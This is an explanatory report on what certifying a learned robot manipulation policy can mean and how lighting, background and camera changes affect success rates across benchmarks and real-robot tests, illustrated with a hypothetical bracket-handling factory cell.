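# Certifying learned robot manipulation policies when the scene looks different

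## What is a learned manipulation policy, and what can it mean to certify one?

Robot manipulation is the use of robots to grasp, move or assemble objects. Factory arms have traditionally followed programmed paths. An engineer sets the start and end positions, software fits a smooth curve between them, and the arm repeats that curve thousands of times. This works well when the part always lies in the same spot. A learned manipulation policy replaces the programmed path with a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements, so the arm can pick up parts that lie a little differently each time. But no engineer wrote the rule that maps images to movements, and new lamps or a repainted wall can change the network's output even when the part, the arm and the job stay the same.

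Certifying a policy means producing evidence about its behaviour that other people can rely on. Such evidence is still scarce in industry. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 broadly pretrained manipulation models against 149 criteria for factory use, and even the best-rated models met only a fraction of them. The exact scores deserve some caution because a language model helped produce the ratings, though the researchers validated them against expert judgements.

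### From camera image to arm movement

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a learned policy as a mapping from observations, the robot's own state and (optionally) a task description to an action or a short sequence of actions. The policy runs in a loop. The cameras take a picture, the network computes an action, a lower-level controller converts the action into joint positions or torques, and the arm moves. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout.

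A common way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded human demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer stores, for each moment $t$, the input $s_t$ (images, joint readings, perhaps an instruction) and the action $\hat{a}_t$ that the person chose. Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest average error:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,\hat{a}_t)\sim D}\left[\,L(\pi(s_t),\hat{a}_t)\,\right]$$

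Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $L$ measures the gap between the policy's action and the person's, for instance as a squared difference. Because the average runs over $D$ alone, a policy can reach a very low error and still choose a poor action for an image unlike any in $D$.

Training with squared error can fail when people demonstrate a task in more than one way. If some demonstrators push a block from the left and others from the right, the average of their movements may not solve the task. Diffusion policies avoid this problem. The method in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with random numbers in place of an action sequence. The network then removes the noise over several passes, each conditioned on the current camera images, until a usable sequence remains. The robot carries out part of that sequence before the policy computes a new one from new images.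 Ten passes took 0.1 seconds on a single Nvidia 3080 graphics card. Because the starting numbers are random, two rollouts from the same scene can differ, so the natural measure of performance is a probability, the success rate.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations to output actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. From one image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot", it produces seven numbers that encode the gripper's next small movement, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Because a language model outputs tokens, its units of text, the designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token,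 as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes.

More recent designs keep the language model but use a separate network to generate the movements. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters and trained only an action network on top of it. In their simulated tasks, the action network refines noise into 16 or 30 movement steps at a time. On a real two-armed robot, each batch of steps took a median of 384 milliseconds. The three terms overlap in ScaleVLA, which learns from demonstrations, takes an instruction, and generates actions by a method closely related to diffusion.

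### The bracket cell, and what counts as a visual shift

In a hypothetical factory cell, an arm with a two-finger gripper takes metal brackets from a grey tray and sets them, one at a time, in the fixture of a press. One camera hangs above the tray and another sits on the arm's wrist. The maker trained the policy by behaviour cloning, on demonstrations that an operator gave over a few days under the hall's original lamps. A worker refills the tray several times per shift. Some months later, the owner installs new lamps and the supplier starts delivering blue trays. The brackets, the press and the instruction stay the same.

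This is a visual distribution shift, meaning that the scene looks different to the cameras than it did in training but the task has not changed. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for distinguishing it from other changes. A change is visual if the distribution of initial images differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert policy, one that succeeds at the task, would have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once.

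By this test, new lamps, a blue tray and a shifted camera are purely visual changes, because the bracket has not moved and the arm's correct path is the same. Moving the bracket to another corner of the tray changes both the picture and the correct path. Starting the arm in a different posture also changes both, as well as the joint readings that many policies take as input. Rewording "take a bracket" as "pick up a bracket" changes only the instruction, but replacing it with "put the bracket back in the tray" also changes the required movement.

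The boundaries are less firm than this suggests. If the instruction is "take a bracket from the grey tray", switching to the blue tray makes it wrong, so the instruction has to change too. The test also compares only initial images, so it misses changes during a rollout, such as a patch of sunlight crossing the tray. Still, it isolates purely visual changes, which are the case of interest. If success drops after one, the cause is how the policy processes images rather than a harder movement, unless the new light hides the bracket altogether.

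### Three meanings of "certify"

In computer science, to certify usually means to prove. A formal proof of robustness shows that a property holds for every input in a set that somebody has defined beforehand. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the standard form. Let $N$ be the network, $P$ a condition that picks out the inputs of interest, and $Q$ a description of the outputs that must not occur. A program, the verifier, then determines whether a counterexample exists:

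$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

If no such $x$ exists, the network behaves correctly on all inputs that satisfy $P$, including untested ones. A developer or researcher, rather than an authority, produces this kind of certificate by running the verifier, and anyone who has the network, $P$ and $Q$ can repeat the check. The proof covers only inputs that satisfy $P$. Network size also limits verification, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. According to Corsi and colleagues, modern robot foundation models are far too large for any existing verifier.

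A test engineer would sample instead. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, treat each rollout as a toss of a coin with an unknown success probability $p$. From the number of successes they compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ by a procedure that satisfies

$$\Pr(\underline{p} \le p) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where the tester chooses the confidence level $1-\alpha$, for example 95%. The method needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works as well for a VLA with billions of parameters as for a small one. Whoever ran the trials issues the certificate, and its value depends on how they ran them. The rollouts must be independent of one another and must all come from the same distribution of conditions. Vincent and colleagues name sunset as a way to break this rule: if the light fades between the early and the late rollouts, the trials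 no longer measure one fixed probability.

A statistical certificate thus covers average performance under the conditions that the testers sampled, so it does not rule out a failure on the next bracket. In the bracket cell, a bound from trials under the old lamps still holds for those lamps. The owner can get a bound for the new lamps by running trials under them, and a tighter bound requires more trials.

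Machine makers and regulators use "certify" in a different sense. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) page *conformity assessment* describes a process that demonstrates whether a product, service or system meets the relevant requirements, which may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract. ISO uses "certification" more narrowly, to mean an independent body's written assurance that the requirements are met. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certifications itself.

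Machines sold in the European Union must meet requirements set by law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines conformity assessment as the process for demonstrating whether a machine fulfils the essential health and safety requirements that apply to it. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, lists the assessment procedures among the regulation's annexes. They range from internal production control, which the manufacturer carries out alone, to type-examination by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The CE marking is the manufacturer's indication that the machine conforms. So a machine whose category allows the manufacturer to do the assessment alone can lawfully carry the mark without a certificate in ISO's sense.

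Conformity assessment covers the whole machine (arm, gripper, press, guards and software together), whereas a proof covers a network and a statistical bound covers a policy under stated conditions. The regulation mainly aims to protect people's health and safety, so a bracket cell that drops every second bracket could comply as long as the dropped brackets don't endanger anyone.

### No formula for "the bracket in the tray"

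A proof needs $P$ and $Q$ in mathematical form, and $P$ is already hard to write for a policy that works from images. With physical coordinates, a few inequalities can state that the bracket lies between the tray's four walls and just above its floor. But the policy receives pixels, and even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. No known formula over those numbers separates all pictures that show a bracket in the tray from all others.

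Specifications for image-based controllers tend to hide this gap behind an ordinary word. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the plain-language example of a controller that "always predicts a RIGHT turn if the input image indicates a RIGHT turn". The difficulty is defining which images "indicate" a right turn. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes the same problem as the need to define, in pixel space, the set of images that the controller should encounter.

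One response is to write the specification over physical states and treat the camera as a function. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the controller receives an image $h(s,\xi)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $\xi$ stands for surroundings such as lighting and weather. The precise requirement is then that every trajectory reaches a goal set of states at some step and never touches an unsafe set. For the bracket cell, the goal would be "bracket seated in the fixture", and the new lamps would be a new value of $\xi$. But a proof now requires $h$, and nobody has an exact formula for how scratched steel looks in a blue tray under a particular lamp. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there was no known established method for modelling the range of real images a system might receive.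 Researchers instead use a generative model, a network trained to produce an image from a state. The proof then covers the images this model can produce, and applying it to the real system requires the further assumption that they match the real camera's images closely enough. The test problems so far are also modest. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) used a simulated braking car and three classic control exercises, including balancing a pole on a cart.

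Another response is to guarantee something weaker that needs no definition of a bracket. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies VLAs against attacks that alter a bounded part of the scene, such as a printed patch. In a certified rollout, the robot executes only actions consistent with those the policy would have predicted with the attack erased. The guarantee applies to a very large policy, but if those predicted actions would miss the bracket, the executed ones may miss it too. It also doesn't cover new lamps, which alter the whole image.

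Statistical certificates avoid the problem with $P$ because testers put real brackets in a real tray and a real camera captures the images, but the testers still need a way to tell whether each rollout succeeded. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that exact true-or-false checks of the final state exist only in simulation, while on a real robot people or programs have to infer success from imperfect sensor data. Success is easier to check in the bracket cell because a switch in the fixture can register a seated bracket, but a robot that folds shirts has no such switch.

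### Task failure and hazard

Task success and the safety of people near the robot are separate properties, and the bracket cell can lose either one without the other. Suppose a reflection on the blue tray shifts the policy's output by two centimetres while nobody is nearby. The gripper misses the bracket, and the arm moves to the press empty. This task failure puts no one at risk, though the policy is commercially useless if it happens in every third rollout.

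Suppose that the policy always completes its task and the cell has no protective devices. The worker reaches into the tray to straighten a bracket while the arm is moving towards it. The gripper strikes the worker's hand, picks up the neighbouring bracket and seats it correctly in the fixture. This rollout counts as a success under the success rate, which Song and colleagues call the most common metric in the field. But a fast-moving arm within reach of a person is a hazard, a potential source of injury, whether or not the robot completes its task.

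The survey by Wan and colleagues lists task success and safety as separate claims that a check on a robot can support. Under the European Union's regulation, the European Commission must decide which categories of machine need a stricter procedure by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and by considering how many people the harm could affect, how long they are exposed and whether they can avoid it. The success rate is not among the criteria. One event can still involve both task success and safety. If the arm sets a bracket crookedly in the fixture, the task has failed, and the bracket becomes a hazard if the press throws it out.

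Hazards are often easier to specify than tasks, which helps anyone who wants a guarantee. Corsi and colleagues observe that a robot may need vision and language to decide which object to approach, but that a distance sensor is enough to tell whether its next movement would cause a collision. They could therefore state safety requirements over a few measured distances or positions and verify a small network that takes these as input, leaving the large model unverified. Their experiments used mobile robots and a two-dimensional test world, whereas an arm that has to touch brackets cannot avoid all contact. The idea is still close to industrial practice, where a safety function such as a protective stop halts the arm when a person comes too near, whatever movement the policy has just computed.

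## Which changes in a scene's appearance make policies fail, and how often?

Two early studies ranked visual changes by the damage they do and disagreed about lighting. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee, Xiao and Finn, 2023) split the gap between familiar and new conditions into separate factors, and lighting was one of the easier factors on a real robot. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) automatically varied object layout, backgrounds, light and camera in a simulator, where lighting ranked among the most damaging changes. Cowling (2026) points out this conflict in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* and offers an explanation for part of it. Later studies, which tested more policies on far more scenes, agree that moving a camera can do great damage, but their results on lighting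 still differ widely.

### How a benchmark varies a scene

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. It has 40 test tasks in four suites, and its test scenes look much like its training scenes. Several VLAs succeed in more than 95% of rollouts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigates the reasons for such scores by changing seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, light, background texture and sensor noise. Under Gao and colleagues' test, the changes to camera, light, background and noise are purely visual.

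The benchmark started with 14,000 candidate variants, 500 for each factor in each suite. Several policies were run on the candidates, the variants that all or most policies solved were removed, and the rest were balanced across subtypes. The final benchmark has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 for the camera, 1,142 for lighting, 1,076 for the background and 1,601 for noise.

The camera variants move the outside camera back to as much as twice its original distance, swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The light variants change the light's colour and direction and the strength of highlights, or switch shadows on and off. The background variants draw wall textures from a set of 950 and also change the table or floor. The noise variants add blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass to the finished image.

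The table gives success rates in percent for four of the tested policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster successor to OpenVLA that also receives images from a wrist camera, and π0 is a VLA that generates its movements with a separate action network. The nominal scores come from unaltered LIBERO scenes.

| Policy | Nominal | Camera | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
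| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 |

OpenVLA fails almost every time when the camera or lighting changes. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate drops by fewer than ten percentage points under new lighting or backgrounds, but by about 40 when the camera is moved. Sampling error is too small to explain these differences. If each variant received one rollout, the 95% interval around OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under new lighting would be about plus or minus two percentage points. However, the variants come from only 40 tasks, so they are weaker evidence about new tasks than the same number of separate tasks would be.

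The selection also removed many easy variants, so the scores don't show how often an average lighting change makes a policy fail. The filtering seems to have had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT's scores. In an earlier set of results, apparently from the unfiltered candidates, it scored 59.7% for camera changes and 85.8% for lighting changes. The best overall score in the study, 79.5% across all seven factors, came from a copy of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues had trained further on shifted scenes.

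### Newer policies and changes during a rollout

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies a similar method to 17 policies, including several from 2026. Some of them are world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop and use those predictions to choose actions. The benchmark has 22 static shifts, set before the rollout starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while the arm is moving. The evaluation uses eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite. The researchers reviewed videos of every altered task in six rounds and removed combinations of task and shift that a robot could not physically complete.

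On the unaltered tasks, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of rollouts. Their average success rates fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% under static shifts, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% under runtime shifts. MolmoAct2, a VLA, had the highest average under static shifts, and LingBot-VA, a world-action model, had the highest under runtime shifts.

These averages reflect more than visual robustness, because many of the shifts move the target, block the arm's path or delay its commands. One static shift, which alters the timing of control but not the picture, took 15 of the 17 policies to 5% or less. Not counting added clutter and look-alike objects, seven of the static shifts are visual: occlusion, object colour, scene appearance, camera pose, image formation (such as field of view or cropping), image quality and the texture of the work surface. The next table averages the published results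 for four of these and one runtime shift over the four suites, in percent.

| Policy | Nominal | Scene appearance | Surface texture | Brief lighting change | Image quality | Camera pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 24.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 15.4 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 16.3 |
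| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 38.3 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 92.7 | 88.3 | 94.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 80.8 | 6.3 |

The scene-appearance shift changes the contrast between objects and background or the look of the whole scene. In one illustrated case, it dims the light to 64% and tints the surroundings. OpenVLA loses 40 points under this shift, while the six newer policies lose at most about seven. None of the 17 policies lost more than six points when the light or exposure changed briefly during the rollout. Changes in camera pose cause larger losses. π0.5, a successor to π0, falls from 93.3% to zero, and even Cosmos Policy, the most robust in the table, loses almost 60 points.

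Most of the published rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 rollouts for each suite and shift. At that size, a single suite's result near 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 13 points either way, so gaps of two or three points in the table could easily be due to chance. The drop in success when the camera pose changes is far larger than this uncertainty.

A high nominal score did not guarantee a high score after a shift. FastWAM beats π0.5 on the unaltered tasks but trails it by about 11 points under static shifts and by almost four under runtime shifts. Blur, noise and similar image faults cut FastWAM's success to about 10%, a weakness π0.5 does not share. The ranking changes even more when only the camera pose shifts. π0 has the lowest nominal score of all 17 policies but the second-highest score under that shift, at 58.8%.

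Testing a policy on changes made before a rollout can also mislead about how it handles changes during one. LingBot-VA completed 6.3% of rollouts when the camera had been moved beforehand, but 60.8% when it moved during execution. Some other changes were harder when they happened during execution. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the object's target location had been changed beforehand, but only 29.2% when it moved midway. A camera that might be bumped during a shift therefore needs a different test from one that will be remounted overnight.

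### Outside camera or wrist camera

In the bracket cell, the effect of moving a camera depends on whether it is the one above the tray or the one on the wrist. The camera factor in *LIBERO-Plus* changes only the outside camera, so a policy that also has a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. This fits OpenVLA-OFT's success rates of 56.4% with a wrist camera and 10.4% without one. Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when all cameras were black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts when only the outside view was black.

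*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the opposite order for the two OpenVLA-OFT versions. Under its camera-pose shift, the version without a wrist camera averages 65.0% and the standard version 15.4%. The shift affects different cameras in different tasks and can also misalign them relative to each other. A plausible explanation is that the standard version has come to depend on the wrist view and the shift often disturbs it. That can't fully explain the result, because π0 also uses several camera views and does much better. Still, the reversal shows that "robust to camera changes" means little unless the tester names the camera. So does the result for the copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on shifted scenes, which reached 92.8% on camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus* but averages 9.6% under the camera-pose shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

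*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simulator from Nvidia, allows a more direct comparison. It took policies trained on demonstrations from real robots and tested them in realistic simulated scenes they had never seen. This avoids a weakness of LIBERO, where a policy can exploit quirks that training and test scenes share. It also makes the benchmark hard. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts on the full set of 120 tasks, so the researchers studied individual changes on two simple tasks, placing a banana in a bowl and placing a banana and a cube in a bowl.

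Yang and colleagues displaced either the outside camera or the wrist camera by random amounts. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of rollouts when the outside camera was displaced and in 60% when the wrist camera was displaced. The rates were 45% and 25% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens, and 50% and 10% for π0. All three policies did worse when the wrist camera was displaced, but the individual rates are imprecise. Yang and colleagues usually ran ten episodes per task, and they note that the 95% interval for ten trials extends about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

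A second analysis looked at how far the cameras had moved in the successful rollouts. The researchers trained a network to estimate the distribution

$$p(\theta \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the displacement of a camera and $p(\theta)$ for the distribution from which they drew it. If displacement didn't matter, the successful rollouts would show the same spread of displacements as all rollouts. For the wrist camera, the estimated distribution instead peaks sharply near zero, so success mostly required the camera to stay close to its original mount. The distribution for the outside camera is broader.

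For the bracket cell, this suggests that the wrist camera's mount deserves at least as much care as the mount of the camera above the tray. A knock against the press could bend the wrist mount slightly, and the arm would keep working with a view it never had in training.

### Changes that coincide

New lamps and new trays may well arrive in the same month, and a policy that tolerates each of them can fail when both are present. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance among successful rollouts, and it is negative exactly when

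$$s_{11}\,s_{00} < s_{10}\,s_{01}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of nominal rollouts, 86% under new light and 60% with a moved camera. If the two changes reduced success independently, the policy would succeed in about 0.86 × 0.60 / 0.97 = 53% of rollouts with both. Fei and colleagues found that success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts for the pairs of changes they tried, so multiplying the results of separate tests would overstate how well this policy does when changes coincide.

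*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger drop when changes are combined. Changing the colour of an object barely affected five policies, which still succeeded in 86.7% to 99.2% of rollouts. With a tighter opening in a different position relative to the object, they succeeded in 69.6% to 87.5%. Adding the colour change to these reduced all five to between 9.2% and 12.9%. This drop may reflect how the researchers built the combined tasks as much as how the policies handle colour, because five quite different policies all scored close to one eighth, which is what a policy would get by solving one of the eight tasks and failing the other seven.

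### New lamps in simulation and on real robots

Yang and colleagues also varied the lighting in their two banana tasks. They changed its colour, added a strong directional light that cast moving shadows, and altered the intensity by a factor of up to 500. Their summary is that the policies were robust, with success rates of 90% to 100%. The detailed results support this for only one of the three policies they list:

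| Lighting | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Moving shadows | 100.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Dim | 90.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Overexposed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 does stay at 90% or above throughout. π0-FAST drops to 70% in dim light. π0 fails almost completely under three of the four conditions, though its results elsewhere in these tasks are so weak that lighting may not be the main cause. The comparison has no column for unaltered light, so the size of the loss is unknown for every policy. For π0.5 the result is still impressive, because this policy had learned from real camera images and had to cope with simulated ones at the same time.

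Simulated light can only suggest what happens in a factory hall, but controlled lighting tests on real robots are rare. Daylight changes during an experiment, and another laboratory can't easily reproduce the same lamp arrangement. *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by putting a robot arm inside a curtained box with eight programmable lamps. A person guided the arm through a task once. The robot then repeated the recorded movement under each lighting condition and ran it backwards to reset the scene, so the recordings differ only in the light. The dataset contains 2,800 real episodes, 200 for each of 14 conditions.

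Each task tests a property of light that should affect it. For colour, the robot stacks a red, a green and a blue cube, and a cube can become almost invisible under lamps of the same colour. For direction, it hangs a dark ring on a branched stand, and both objects cast strong shadows. For intensity, it sorts silver objects with matte, glossy and metallic surfaces at 140, 700 or 1,400 lux (the unit of illuminance, the amount of light that falls on a surface). The steel brackets in the factory cell would be most similar to these silver objects.

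Even in such a box, changing one property of light tends to change another. In the ring task, four lamps together gave 330 lux, while a single lamp from the front, rear, left or right gave between 73 and 82 lux. Comparing the single-lamp conditions with each other isolates direction fairly well, but comparing any of them with the four-lamp condition mixes direction with a fourfold drop in brightness. In the cube task, white light reached 700 lux and blue light only 72.

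Cowling ran a simpler test on a small, low-cost arm with two USB cameras, on consecutive days in November 2026. He trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of one task, putting a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red balls. Two policies, ACT and a diffusion policy, are comparatively small networks, and the other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are VLAs. Each policy attempted the task ten times at about 520 lux, close to the lighting in the demonstrations, and ten times at about 45 lux. The ball lay in the same ten positions in both conditions.

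| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The intervals for single policies are so wide that they rule out almost nothing of practical interest. The combined result is more informative, but it is compatible with a substantial loss as well as a gain. Cowling estimates a 19% probability that the average drop is at least 10 points and about a 2% probability that it is at least 20 points.

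The dimming had so little effect because the recorded images darkened much less than the room. Light at the camera positions fell by about 90%, but the mean brightness of the image fell by only 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera. Brightness values in ordinary image files are not proportional to light, so Cowling converted them and found that the front image corresponded to about 7% less light and the wrist image to about 38% less.

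After the rollouts, Cowling found that both cameras were set to automatic exposure and automatic white balance. Automatic exposure makes a camera collect light for longer, or amplify its signal more, when the scene is dark. This is the most likely reason the images stayed nearly constant, but he did not repeat the test with exposure locked to confirm this. The experiment therefore does not show how the four policies would handle darker images.

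In normal light, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, even though the illuminance was about the same. The images from the dim room matched the training colours more closely. Part of the reason may be that Cowling dimmed the room by switching off the artificial lamps and screening the daylight, which changed the source and direction of the light as well as its amount. Judging by lux alone, an evaluator would have classed the normal light as familiar and the dim light as a large shift, the opposite of how this camera's colours compared with training.

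The study has other limits. One person placed the ball and judged every rollout, and knew the light level while doing so. Normal and low light were tested on different days. The study covers one arm, one task and one trained copy of each policy, and it did not test hard shadows, glare or light brighter than in training.

### Why the results on lighting differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the policies they test. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA scored 8.1% and OpenVLA-OFT 88.7% on the same light variants, so lighting could look devastating or minor depending on which policy a study used. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera, whose close view changes less with the lighting. The camera can't explain the whole gap, since the version of OpenVLA-OFT without one still scored 76.8%.

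Policies with the same name can also score very differently. π0 scored 85.0% under the light changes in *LIBERO-Plus* after training on LIBERO's own simulated scenes, while the version in *RoboLab*, trained on real images, scored between zero and 70%. The baselines differ too. π0 completes 94.2% of unaltered rollouts in *LIBERO-Plus* but 63.8% in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which uses only eight of the 40 tasks. Comparing scores across these studies therefore has to start with the baseline in each.

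The studies also lack a common scale for how severe a change is. *RoboLab* varies light intensity by a factor of 500, Cowling by 11.5 and *RoboLight* by ten, whereas the example from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* dims the scene by about a third. The difficulty levels in *LIBERO-Plus* have no physical unit. *LIBERO-Plus* assigns a variant to level 1 if four reference policies all solved it and to level 5 if none did. These levels are useful for sorting tasks, but an engineer can't tell from a lux meter reading which level a new lighting setup belongs to.

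Cowling suggests that lighting changes seem to hurt policies more in simulation partly because a simulator alters the rendered image directly, while a real camera adjusts its exposure and white balance before the policy receives the image. If so, *THE COLOSSEUM* and the 2023 study could both be right about what they measured. The explanation fits the results on Cowling's own robot, but none of these studies compared locked and automatic exposure on the same policy. It also doesn't explain why π0.5 tolerated extreme lighting in simulation in *RoboLab*.

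Automatic exposure brightens or darkens the whole image, so it cannot remove the arm's shadow or a reflection on a steel bracket. White balance cannot restore the contrast of a red cube under purely red lamps. If the new lamps in the bracket cell are only dimmer, the camera may compensate for most of the change, but lamps that shine from another angle may cause reflections in places on the brackets where there were none in the demonstrations.

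Cowling recommends comparing the brightness, saturation and white balance of new images with those of the training images, and recording the camera settings along with the illuminance. To test the policy itself, he recommends locking the exposure at the value used in training. The owner of the bracket cell instead needs to know whether the arm will still pick up brackets under the new lamps, so the cameras should run with their production settings, including automatic exposure.

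## Why does a changed appearance change the robot's actions?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to lower its average error on the demonstrations, so the policy can use any image feature that predicts the demonstrator's next movement. Suppose the operator of the bracket cell recorded morning demonstrations with brackets in the left half of the tray and afternoon ones with brackets in the right half, and sunlight reached the tray only in the morning. A policy could then pick the correct half from the sunlight alone. It would do well on the recorded images, but on a cloudy morning it would reach for the right half even if the brackets were in the left.

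### Cues that predict an action without causing it

Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the factors behind an observation $x$ into task-relevant ones, $u$, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant ones, $v$, such as background and viewpoint. The correct action $y$ depends only on $u$. A policy $\pi$ has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on $v$:

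$$\pi(y\mid x)\neq\pi(y\mid u)$$

This can happen when $u$ and $v$ go together in the training data, as the half of the tray and the sunlight did. Xing and colleagues measure the link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if $u$ and $v$ are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. They consider a dataset of two equally large parts that share no values of $u$ or $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent within each part, then

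$$\bar{I}(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ in both parts, in bits, and so measures how varied each part is. If each part contains one bracket position and one kind of light, $C$ is 0 and the light gives the position away completely. With four equally frequent positions and four equally frequent kinds of light in each part, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the measure falls to one third. Recording both halves of the tray under the same mix of light would bring it to zero.

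Large robot datasets tend to have the same weakness. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds over a million episodes, but different groups recorded its parts independently. Each part has little variety and overlaps little with the others. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. In a test on a real robot, the researchers trained π0 further on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. Given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first, because it had learned to choose the task by the camera position.

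The robot's own readings can serve as a shortcut too. When Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid these readings from several policies on LIBERO in *ViewPACT*, performance dropped sharply. Retraining the policies from images alone recovered much of the loss, so the images already contained much of the necessary information. Fei and colleagues found a similar neglect of language in OpenVLA-OFT. With an empty instruction, the policy did almost as well as before on LIBERO's object suite. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene as the target, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to repeat the original movement. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some policies carried out the usual grasp even after the target object had disappeared, although the researchers caution that such observations don't prove memorisation.

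Correlated cues cannot explain every failure under new lamps. If the operator records all demonstrations under identical light, the light carries no information about the bracket's position. The policy can still fail under other lamps, because no demonstration determined how the network should respond to images taken under them.

### A moved camera changes where each pixel points

Camera position affects the image even if the policy has learned no misleading cue. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) writes the image as $o=h(s,c)$, where $s$ is the physical state of the scene and robot and $c$ stands for the camera parameters. A policy is robust to viewpoint if the distribution

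$$\pi(a\mid h(s,c),q,\ell)$$

stays the same for every $c$ in the range of use, where $a$ is the action, $q$ the robot's own readings and $\ell$ the instruction. So the image changes with the camera while the action must not. A policy trained with a single camera position can fit its demonstrations with a fixed translation from image positions to arm positions, and that translation is correct only for that camera.

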